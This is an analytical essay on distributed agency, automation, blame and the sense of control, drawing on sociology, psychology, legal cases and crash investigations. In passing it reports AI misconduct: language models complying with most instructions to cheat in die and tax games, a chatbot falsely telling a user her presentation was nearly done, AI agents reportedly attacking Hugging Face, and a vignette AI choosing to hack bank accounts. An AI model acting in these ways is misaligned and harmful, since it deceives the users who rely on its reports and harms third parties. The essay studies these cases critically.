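Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, summarise a 2019 paper by Johnson and Verdicchio on Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Johnson and Verdicchio allow that users, designers and computational artefacts can act together, which they call "triadic agency", but they hold that only the people contribute intentions, because AI is computational and intentions are not.

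Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being officially tested and reduced the car's emissions only during the test. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer could place the software at the level of contingency, because it made a difference and selected between two modes. That helps explain how the fraud worked, but the software was not one of the fraudsters, since it had no part in deciding to deceive the regulators.

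Kropp and Renner object that Johnson and Verdicchio overlook how often people behave automatically. This is a fair point about bank clerks, but it hardly applies to the Volkswagen example, because designing a system to cheat emissions tests is deliberate. Their better objection is that some neuroscientists would dispute the claim that intentions are not computational. If those neuroscientists are right, a machine could in principle have purposes of its own, though Johnson and Verdicchio could still say that Volkswagen's software had none.

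### The levels and present AI

In *Distributed agency & digital technology*, Rammert (2025) presents his approach as a successor to actor-network theory, which is associated with Latour. The book covers cases such as air traffic control and driverless cars, and Rammert examines both how control is distributed and how people attribute it. These can change independently. For example, an airline could hand most landings over to software while passengers still credited the pilot.

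Schrape has adapted the three levels to recent AI by expanding them to five. He divides contingency into two levels, choosing between given courses of action and generating new ones. He also adds a level above intentionality for "cognitive transfer", the ability to carry experience from one area of life into another. John Boyd Dunlop, for instance, developed the air-filled bicycle tyre after working with rubber as a vet.

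In March 2025, Schrape thought that generative AI could produce new courses of action, as navigation systems had done in their own field for decades. He thought that chatbots could be said to act intentionally in limited settings at most, and that attempts to model cognitive transfer still worked only in narrow fields. AI has since advanced so much that his assessment is no longer a reliable guide to what it can do.

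The levels themselves are still useful. An agent that finds a payment page broken while booking a trip might write a short program to complete the purchase another way, which is more than choosing from a set of given options.

Today's agents can also explain what they did, which was Giddens's test for the highest level. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, advise keeping observable machine behaviour separate from people's interpretations of it. An agent's explanation is observable behaviour, but it does not by itself establish the interpretation that the agent meant what it wrote.

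### A boy, his therapists and a wristband

Kropp, a sociologist, and Renner, a child psychiatrist, use a composite therapy case to argue that people and machines can jointly produce an action, which they call co-agency. They wrote the case for discussion, drawing on what they had seen in two research projects on sensors in online psychotherapy, so it provides no evidence that the treatment works.

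Noah is in kindergarten when the COVID-19 pandemic begins. He learns to wash his hands after going out and before meals, and does it so conscientiously that it becomes automatic. Within two years it has become a compulsion. He wants the soap to himself and later demands that his father use a different sink. His family follows his rules to keep him calm, which makes matters worse. Three years later he is in therapy, and his therapists offer him a wristband as part of a study.

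The wristband measures how well Noah's skin conducts electricity and how the intervals between his heartbeats vary, both of which can indicate stress. When his stress rises, the wristband gives him a gentle signal to use the mental techniques he has learned for resisting the urge to wash. His therapists see him for 45 minutes a week and hope the device will help him in between. Noah is keen to try it so that his sore hands can heal. His father worries that the family will come to depend on a device that nobody has fully tested.

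Suppose the wristband signals and Noah leaves the tap alone. The automatic behaviour is his, and the machine interrupts it so that he can decide. In Rammert's terms, the signal helps Noah move from routine to reflection. Frankfurt would probably compare him to the unwilling addict, whose craving defeats the desire he wants to act on. If so, the device can make Noah more autonomous by helping him act on that desire. Kropp and Renner complicate the comparison by noting that he may sometimes choose to keep the compulsion for a while because washing relieves his stress.

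The term "co-agency" is useful here because the parts also change one another. The wristband may adjust its threshold as it gathers data, and Noah and his parents may learn which situations set it off. If they start avoiding those situations, the therapists will count this as a failure, because avoidance strengthens the anxiety. The device would have worked as designed and Noah would have followed its signals, but his life would have become more restricted.

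The wristband can also be wrong. There is little comparative data on children, and the two measurements may conflict. The wristband might prompt Noah to do a calming exercise during a football match. It cannot detect its own malfunctions, so a person has to notice them.

Noah and the wristband act together, but they are not equal partners. The therapists hope that he will eventually manage without it, and this hope for independence applies only to Noah. It also gives them a way to judge whether the device has helped him govern himself. If he still needs a signal years later to know that he is tense, he may have exchanged one dependence for another, even if his hands have healed.

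### The ironies of automation

People who rely on automation still have to cope when it fails. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation" in places such as industrial control rooms. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator with the hardest parts, which they could not work out how to automate.

The operator also loses the practice needed to handle them. Skills fade with disuse, and someone who has not been running a process has a poorer sense of what it is doing. Telling the operator to watch closely is not enough, because people struggle to keep their attention on a screen for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in training.

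This applies to the flight to Tenerife. If the autopilot flies smoothly for years, the pilot gets little practice at flying by hand, and may have to do so only when something has already gone wrong. Pilots therefore use simulators to rehearse landing without the autopilot. The Waymo agent who misjudged the school bus was in a related position, because the software passed on a difficult situation from a drive the agent had not been following.

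Kropp and Renner apply the lesson to therapy. They want therapists to be able to assess a patient with and without sensor data, and they worry that Noah will learn less about his own emotions if the wristband always alerts him first. Unlike the pilot, however, Noah does not yet have the skill that the device might erode. The wristband may help him learn, like stabilisers on a child's bicycle, if someone takes it away in time.

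Engineers may eventually automate some of the difficult situations too, and a machine that never needed a person to take over would not have this problem. Until then, an organisation that calls the operator a safeguard has to give her practice and enough time to understand what is happening, or she is mainly there to take the blame.

### Who answers for the result

The most serious objection to distributed agency is that it leaves nobody responsible for the result. If the pilot, the controllers, the airline and the autopilot all fly the plane, each of the people involved can blame the others when it crashes. Kropp and Renner favour distributed agency, but they warn that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that someone else is taking responsibility.

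Organisations can make this easier. Yasseri and colleagues point out that a machine's output can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules, even when the machine doesn't understand its role as a human would. If a bank requires its clerks to follow a credit score, for example, a clerk who turns down a loan can truthfully tell the applicant that he had no choice.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer reply that treating action as distributed among people and machines can make responsibility more precise. After an air accident, investigators study the flight recorder, and courts hearing damages claims divide responsibility among many parties. They may consider the pilot, the software, the engines, ground maintenance and air traffic control, which gives a far more detailed account than a choice between "human error" and "technical failure".

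This reply works well for aviation, where planes carry recorders and officials investigate accidents. It works less well for a wristband that gives a child bad advice for months, since there may be no detailed record and nobody whose job is to look for one. Even in aviation, a court that traces a crash to an engine still has to decide whether the manufacturer, the airline or a maintenance firm should pay damages.

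A more general reply is that contributing to an action is different from having to answer for it. Rammert describes research by Edwin Hutchins, who watched a navigation team bring a warship into San Diego harbour after its navigation system had failed. Some of the crew took bearings while others plotted them on a chart, and they settled into a new way of working that nobody had planned. Finding the ship's position took the whole team and its instruments. But the captain would have had to answer for it if the ship had run aground, because navies assign that duty in advance. Johnson and Verdicchio can therefore accept that agency is distributed and still insist that only people answer for the outcome.

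The law can assign duties in a similar way. Schrape outlines a proposal by the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, who match the form of liability to how closely people and machines are connected:

- Where a system assists someone, the law treats it as that person's or company's agent, much as an employer answers for an employee's work.
- Where people and machines work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the company at the centre of the arrangement may be liable.
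- Where many systems interact and nobody can trace the damage to a single source, a fund or insurance scheme set up beforehand pays the victims.

The proposal ensures that victims do not go without compensation just because an action had many contributors. The fund does less to deter carelessness, though, because it spreads the cost among companies that may have behaved very differently. Regulators could reduce this problem by charging more to companies whose systems are involved in more accidents.

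Kropp and Renner focus on preventing harm and give seven guidelines for developing such technologies. They advise developers to keep systems open to revision, consider how the systems might spread to other uses, and check whether conditions change when a research device becomes a product. They also advise developers to keep validating the device's measurements, look for unintended consequences, take precautions against errors that spread through the network, and design for human needs.

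These are sensible aims, but guidelines addressed to a whole network can recreate the problem they are meant to solve, because if everyone should validate the measurements, each participant may leave it to the others. Kropp and Renner argue that responsibility cannot be attributed to separate actors at all, which seems too strong. They also observe that particular people and organisations authorise the use of AI, and that the AI itself never does. Whoever authorises Noah's wristband could be required to name the person who checks its calibration and the person who decides when he should stop wearing it.

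## How people come to see a machine as autonomous, and whom they hold responsible

Passengers credit the pilot with a flight, though many people and machines contributed to it. People simplify in a similar way when they say a car "decided" to brake or a chatbot "wanted" to help. Attributing autonomy means treating a person or machine as the source of its own actions, whether or not it is. This attribution depends on what a machine can do, how it moves, looks and talks, and what its makers call it. It can change whom people blame when something goes wrong.

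### Moving shapes, faulty computers and chatbots

In a study published in 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box with a flap that opens and shuts, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film in mostly geometrical terms. The others saw living beings, usually people, and a typical account involved two men fighting over a woman.

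The shapes have no faces, so their movement was enough to make them seem alive. Some of the effect comes from how they seem to chase and avoid one another, but even a single shape can look alive. In 2000, Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman found that the more sharply a lone dot changed speed and direction, the more alive it seemed to viewers, as if it were moving itself.

Unpredictable behaviour has a similar effect. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Adam Waytz and colleagues found that people whose computers often malfunctioned were more likely to feel that the computers had minds of their own. They suggest that people who can't explain a machine's behaviour make sense of it by imagining intentions. If Johnson and Verdicchio are also right that unpredictability usually comes from a lack of information, a car may seem more autonomous to a passenger than to the engineer who built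 it.

Human-like speech can be persuasive even when the program behind it is simple. Rehak recounts that in 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by putting users' own words into ready-made questions or replying with phrases such as "Please go on." To Weizenbaum's astonishment, people credited it with empathy and a personality. Researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

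Faces and gestures also make a machine seem more autonomous. Bächle called humanoid robots with social features the most autonomous artificial agents, because their bodies let them form more relations with their surroundings. Legs and hands may well reduce a robot's need for help, but a face does not, so under Johnson and Verdicchio's definition a face would not make a robot more autonomous.

A driving aid's name can also affect what people think it can do. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on what they thought was safe when using driving aids that he identified only by name. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for names such as "Driving Assistant Plus". This was not safe with any of the five aids, which were all at driving level 2. Some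 drivers probably recognised "Autopilot" as Tesla's product, so the company's reputation may have contributed to the difference.

### Useful descriptions and true ones

Talking about a machine as if it had a mind can be reasonable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, someone would calculate the effects of the currents in its circuits, which would take far too long. From the design stance, they would work through its program, assuming it runs as designed. From the intentional stance, the only realistic one for an opponent during a game, they would assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will choose a good move.

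Dennett described a programmer who said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". No line of the code contained this thought, but the remark was a good guide to how the program played.

A description can be useful without being true. Sailors can navigate by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. Likewise, a chess player can assume that the computer wants to win without believing it would mind losing.

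Dennett held that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail, and that there is nothing more to having them. In a well-known objection, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. People could predict its replies by assuming that it understood them, even though it was only looking the replies up.

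This disagreement matters less for responsibility than it might seem, because whether an intentional description predicts a machine's behaviour does not settle who should answer for that behaviour. Even if a chess computer wants to win in some sense, it did not choose to play chess, and nobody could ask it to pay damages.

### Testing the word "autonomous"

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) tested how descriptions of a machine affect people's judgements of its autonomy. They told 254 Americans about an imaginary assistant called Corion. Half read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and had once abandoned its calculations to read about wind. The others read that it could do neither. The first group rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average, and the second at 12. The difference between the two averages,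 divided by the typical spread of the answers, was 3.2. Psychologists call this measure Cohen's *d* and usually consider 0.8 large.

That mostly confirms that participants believed what they read. Another 256 people read nothing about independence but were told either that Corion had feelings or that it had none. More surprisingly, those told it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher (*d* = 1.6). A company could therefore make its chatbot seem more independent just by making it sound moved or hurt.

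In three of the experiments, people who read that Corion was autonomous also saw AI in general as slightly more of a threat (*d* = 0.28 in the first). They were no more in favor of banning advanced AI.

In the second experiment of *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car from either a man called Tim or a robot called Salesbot. In some versions the seller could set prices alone, and in others the seller needed a manager's approval. Participants rated the independent sellers' autonomy at 5.4 out of 7, against 3.8 for the supervised ones (*d* = 1.4). They also rated Tim as more autonomous than Salesbot (4.9 against 4.3), although the descriptions matched. The independent sellers were also "highly competent", so the experiment can't separate the effect of independence from that of skill.

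Some participants were offered the car for $5,000, about a sixth of its value. They wondered what was wrong with it and suspected both the seller and Steve of a hidden agenda. When the seller was a human, Tim, people suspected Steve less if Tim set his own prices, but when the seller was a robot, Salesbot, its independence made no detectable difference to how much they suspected Steve. People may keep suspecting the person behind a robot even after reading that it acts alone, though the difference between Tim and Salesbot fell just short of statistical significance.

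### Autonomous weapons as a political image

Governments also have reasons to present machines as autonomous, or to avoid doing so. In *"Autonomous weapons" as a geopolitical signifier in a national power play* (2022), Bächle and Jascha Bareis compared public military strategies and position papers on AI from China and the United States. They argue that weapons entirely beyond human control are more a conceptual possibility than a military reality. The term "autonomous weapons" is still politically useful because it suggests technological leadership, and each government can define it to suit its interests.

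Much depends on how a government defines an autonomous weapon, as the Chinese and American definitions show. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, China counted a weapon as unacceptably autonomous only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on using it without giving up much. The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons much more broadly but does not forbid them. Its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves commanders and officials to work out what is appropriate.

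Bächle and Bareis conclude that such conflicting meanings make common rules harder to agree on. Governments with opposed interests might fail to agree even with a shared definition, but without one they can all claim to oppose autonomous weapons while meaning different things. *Autonomy, autonomous systems and robots*, an overview from the Berlin research institute HIIG, argues that images from fiction strongly influence how people experience AI. Someone who pictures the Terminator may not realise that a dispute about autonomous weapons can concern ordinary military software.

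### Who gets the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the person. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient about faulty software, and suggested that national safety rules might work better than leaving standards to the courts.

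Later research partly supports this account. Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) asked people about crashes of partly automated cars. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid.

However, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites studies from 2021 and 2025 in which people blamed self-driving systems more than they blamed humans. These results need not conflict, since people may be stricter with software that drives alone than with a human driver, yet still expect the human to step in when the two share control.

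Carro and Lagnado studied how blame changes with an AI's autonomy. In their story, a person and an AI contribute to a theft from bank accounts. Participants rated how much each was to blame, from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The person asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
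| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the person to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money and the person chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

The first two rows suggest that blame moves from the person to the AI as the AI becomes more autonomous. But the person's intentions also become innocent, because they ask for money instead of ordering a theft. An AI that chooses its own goal is more autonomous than one that chooses only the method, yet the ratings in the second and third rows are almost the same. Participants may therefore have cared less about the AI's autonomy itself than about who chose to do something wrong.

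They still blamed people more than machines, giving a person who chose hacking a blame score of 94 and an AI that made the same choice a score of 74.

Carro and Lagnado then added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company discovered before release that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the company had not run the tests. Participants saw the company as a major cause of the theft in both versions. They held the user less responsible when the company was included, but their view of the AI hardly changed.

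The way a machine is described can also affect how much people blame its user. When Carro and Lagnado presented the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done nothing different. A lawyer defending the user might therefore want to describe the AI's parts in detail.

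### Cheating at one remove

Machines can also affect how people behave before there is any blame to assign. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent per point reported, so they could gain by lying. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

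About 95% of people who reported their own die rolls were honest. When people wrote an explicit rule for a program to follow for each number, such as reporting a 2 as a 6, about 75% were honest. When they chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, the share fell to about half. When they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest. The results were similar in a second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

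The last figure needs some care because the researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest. Someone who set it at random would have had a one in seven chance of counting as honest. But the main findings also held when the researchers measured how far people inflated their reports.

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit without spelling out the lie. A manager who tells her staff to "hit the target, I don't care how" gains the same advantage. The effect may therefore depend more on how people give instructions than on whether a machine receives them. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not ask for significantly more cheating from a machine than from a person in the die game, and in a similar game about taxes the difference was small.

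But the machines complied much more often. People who received instructions to cheat fully complied with 25% to 40% of them, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4, complied with about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. A firm prohibition at the end of the user's instructions worked best at stopping the models. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how current ones would behave.

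Delegation can make dishonesty less uncomfortable, but it doesn't always make people behave worse. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people were no less generous when a partner had chosen to hand a decision to a language model than when the model had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a game in which a group loses money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. Groups did better when their members delegated, partly because someone who has chosen a generous program in advance can't be tempted to turn selfish halfway through.

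### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea by studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

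On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. She had a television talent show playing on her phone and was looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash.

The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a crossing. The company had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, and had cut the staff in each car from two to one.

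In its 2019 report, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family, stopped testing in Arizona, and sold its self-driving division in 2020. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

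Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job and Uber forbade drivers to use their phones. But Uber created most of the risk, yet only Vasquez faced criminal charges. A company that asks one person to watch a car that nearly always drives itself should expect that person's attention to drift, as Bainbridge had pointed out 35 years earlier. Uber could have kept a second person in the car or checked on its drivers more often.

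Elish's term does not by itself show that an operator is innocent. To judge whether the blame is fair, investigators can ask what the operator could realistically have done and who decided to put her in that position.

### When calling a machine autonomous helps

Rehak thinks it is a mistake to say that AI systems "act" or "decide", because such language diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy these systems for their own purposes. Johnson and Verdicchio add that AI researchers share responsibility for public confusion, since the word "autonomous" makes people think of something beyond human control.

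Their concern is reasonable, but avoiding these words can make a machine's behaviour harder to predict. A cyclist next to a driverless car needs to predict what it will do in the next two seconds, and "it has seen me and will let me pass" may be the best prediction she can make. Someone supervising an AI agent may foresee trouble by asking what it is trying to achieve and what stands in its way. Telling them that the software only follows its design would be true but wouldn't help them much.

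People can also call a machine autonomous without excusing anyone. In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants held both the AI and its developer highly responsible.

The intentional stance becomes risky when people expect a machine to want what a person in its place would want. A road worker might assume that a car that stops for pedestrians will also avoid a lane closed with cones, because a careful driver would. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to avoid such lanes. The stance is therefore only as good as the evidence about what the machine detects and pursues, and people who rely on the stance need to find out where it fails.

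### Whose act is it in court?

So far, courts have generally held the people or firms behind software responsible for what it does. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could wait until after his flight to claim a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline then refused to pay it. A tribunal in British Columbia ruled against the airline in 2024. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

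That was an easy case, because a customer who relies on an airline's website should not have to work out which parts of it are automated. Cases that depend on what somebody knew are harder. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whether one party to trades made entirely by software had known that the prices were a mistake. It considered what the programmer had known. That approach works for a program whose rules somebody wrote, but less well for an AI agent whose developers cannot predict its individual actions.

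Since January 2026, a California statute has barred people and companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

Foreseeability is central to the suit that California brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case concerns a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models. The state calls it "OpenAI's attack" and alleges that it was "entirely foreseeable" because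 the company tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

The state's lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, but they also describe the agents as autonomous and the models as unpredictable. These positions can be consistent, because a company can foresee that a system may cause harm without knowing exactly what it will do. A zoo that leaves a tiger's cage open, for example, can foresee that somebody may get hurt, even if it cannot predict whom the tiger will bite. On this reasoning, the more unpredictable OpenAI knew its models to be, the more precautions it should have taken. The state alleges that the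 company knew of the danger and failed to take adequate precautions, and the court will have to decide whether that is true.

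## Feeling in control and being in control

People can misjudge their own part in an action as well as a machine's. A woman at a pedestrian crossing in New York presses the button, the lights change, and she walks across thinking that she changed them. Most such buttons do nothing, because timers run the lights, according to Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects. The woman at the crossing has the feeling without the control. Moore gives an example of the reverse, quoting a patient with schizophrenia who said of the fingers picking up a pen, "I don't control them," although the movement was the patient's own.

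A technology can change what people are able to do, how much they feel able to do, or both. Researchers tend to study one or the other. Bennett and colleagues reviewed work on human-computer interaction and found that papers on ageing and disability mostly dealt with material constraints such as poor health, while papers on games and social media usually dealt with how free and in control people felt.

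### Ratings and time estimates

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people, for instance, to rate from 0 to 3 how far they caused something. But participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. The feeling is also so faint that few people notice it when they switch on a lamp, so they may work out an answer only when asked. Moore separates this background feeling from the considered judgement, and the two can differ. A woman alone in a room who flips a switch and hears an unexpected bang may not feel that she caused it, but she will probably conclude that she did.

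Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, described an indirect measure of the feeling of control. Nine people watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been at that moment. In other trials they reported when they heard a tone. When the key press produced the tone 250 milliseconds later, people placed the press 15 milliseconds later than when no tone followed, and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier than when they heard it alone. In effect, the perceived gap shrank from 250 milliseconds to 189.

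The researchers also used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make people's hands twitch, then played the same tone. This time the perceived gap grew, to about 308 milliseconds. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain ties voluntary actions to their effects, and called this "intentional binding". Many later experiments skip the clock and ask people to estimate the delay. A shorter estimate is supposed to indicate a stronger sense of agency.

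Critics doubt that intention shortens the gap. People may experience any cause and effect as closer together than two unrelated events. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) tested this in virtual reality. Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it move by itself. The delay before the tone seemed as short to those who watched the hand as to those who pressed the button.

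Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that mixing short and long delays had led people to guess somewhere in the middle, which would hide any difference. They grouped trials with the same delay together and tested 26 people. The average estimate was 271 milliseconds when participants pressed the button and 335 milliseconds when they watched a virtual hand press it, as the intention theory predicts. But the difference also appeared when they mixed the delays as Suzuki and colleagues had done, so mixing cannot be the whole explanation. It remains unclear why the original experiment came out differently.

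*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) reports a more problematic result for the measure. Students held a motorised arm to steer a cursor to one of two virtual buttons, then estimated how long a tone took to sound. In some trials they steered alone, and in others a computer picked the button and pulled their hand towards it. On a scale from −3 to +3, students rated their agency at 2.57 on average when alone and −2.24 with the computer, but their time estimates barely differed, averaging about 495 and 488 milliseconds. The estimates were more informative when two students shared the cursor, as those who felt they were pressing the button intentionally gave shorter estimates, relative to their solo trials, than those who did not.

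Time estimates can evidently miss a loss of control that people report plainly when asked. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) adds that ratings and indirect measures often fail to correlate. Anyone who wants to know how a technology makes people feel should probably still ask them, and treat time estimates as supporting evidence at most.

### Who chose the heading?

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both kinds of measure to study autopilots. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert pilots, watched an aircraft follow its route on a screen. When another aircraft got in the way, the participant or the autopilot had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to apply it. A message appeared 0.75 to 2.25 seconds later, showing the participant whether the manoeuvre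 had worked.

The researchers varied how much of the task the computer did. At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the heading, entered it and pressed the button. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, it also entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the participant only watched. With each increase in automation, participants gave lower ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre and longer estimates of the delay.

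This was a small study, and at the highest level participants had no button press to time, so they timed the delay from a light and a sound instead. At the shortest delay, the time estimates did not differ. But the ratings are easy to believe. At three of the four levels, participants pressed the same button with the same effect, yet they felt less responsible for the manoeuvre when the computer had done more of the work beforehand.

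Some organisations keep a human in the loop by having someone approve a computer's decisions. It should concern them that the approver may have full authority to refuse and still not feel like the author of what follows. According to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, researchers have proposed losing this sense of authorship as one reason why operators struggle to take over when automation fails. Lack of practice, which Bainbridge emphasised, is another, and both could easily affect the same operator.

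Berberian and colleagues hoped their work would lead to guidelines for increasing pilots' feeling of control. Whether this is a good idea depends on how designers do it. Their participants felt less in control because they had less control. Letting a pilot choose the heading would restore both the control and the feeling, whereas giving the button a more satisfying click might restore only the feeling, as the button at the crossing does.

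Generative AI can affect people even earlier, while they are making up their minds. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether to complain about her landlord, follows its advice and sends a letter it drafted. She presses "send" herself and knows the letter will go, so a test of her control over the sending would show no problem. Kong argues that the usual measures cover actions and their outcomes but not the experience of making up one's own mind, and proposes adding this experience as a separate level. Such a measure would be useful, but it would still record only an experience. People whose writing assistants had shifted their opinions mostly did not notice the slant, and they might have reported that they had made up their own minds.

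### Fifty-one daily chatbot users

Laboratory studies last about an hour, but people use chatbots for years. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used a chatbot every day. Most of them used ChatGPT. Participants first kept a video diary of three notable experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed each participant for about two hours at home or at work, and often went through recent chats with them. In each city, they also interviewed four participants with a friend or relative, who could contradict them, and called four again later.

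Beacock and colleagues wanted to know whether people felt more capable of shaping their lives, which is different from the momentary feeling of control that Haggard and Berberian measured. Most felt more capable, and the researchers sorted the gains they described into five dimensions.

- Instrumental gains are in getting things done. Liam had to fix a door and did not know the name of a part, so he photographed it and ChatGPT recognised it.
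- Cognitive gains are in thinking clearly. Lazar discussed philosophy with a chatbot to structure his thoughts.
- Affective gains are in understanding and managing emotions. Angela used a chatbot to reach some clarity when she was angry.
- Relational gains are in dealing with other people. Teddy turned an interviewer's LinkedIn page into a personality profile and used it to plan for a job interview.
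- Structural gains are in dealing with institutions and other complex systems. Koh, who was looking for support services for his autistic son, learned enough to test whether clinicians knew their subject.

Structural gains were the least common. Koh's was modest, since he became better at finding his way through a system but no more able to change it. Participants generally did not feel that AI gave them any influence over the job market, the government or AI itself. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Germany, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

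Chatbots' mistakes did little to put people off. Rhonda, who runs a small business, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it, partly because she credited it with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. Sal, a medical student, was given a false figure for an investment by a chatbot and said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

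Beacock and colleagues take this as evidence that theories built on trust no longer explain why people use AI. According to these theories, people rely on a machine as long as it performs well and stop when it fails. The researchers think that chatbot users instead weigh the errors against how capable the chatbot makes them feel. But they recruited only people who used chatbots every day. Someone who lost trust in chatbots after a ruined presentation and quit would not have been included, so the study cannot measure how often mistakes lead people to stop using chatbots.

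How much more in control people felt varied with their circumstances. Angela had several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called the chatbot her advisor and her "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends, thought of it as a tool and used it for paperwork and lesson plans. Isaac, also in Singapore, felt no more in control than before. He had grown up believing that he had a say in his own life, and looking things up with a chatbot did not change that.

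People who lacked confidence could fare worse. Lila kept asking ChatGPT to revise her work emails, then blamed herself for the wasted time. She said the habit reinforced her belief that whatever it wrote must be better than anything she could do. Even people who felt more capable often worried about the future. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head.

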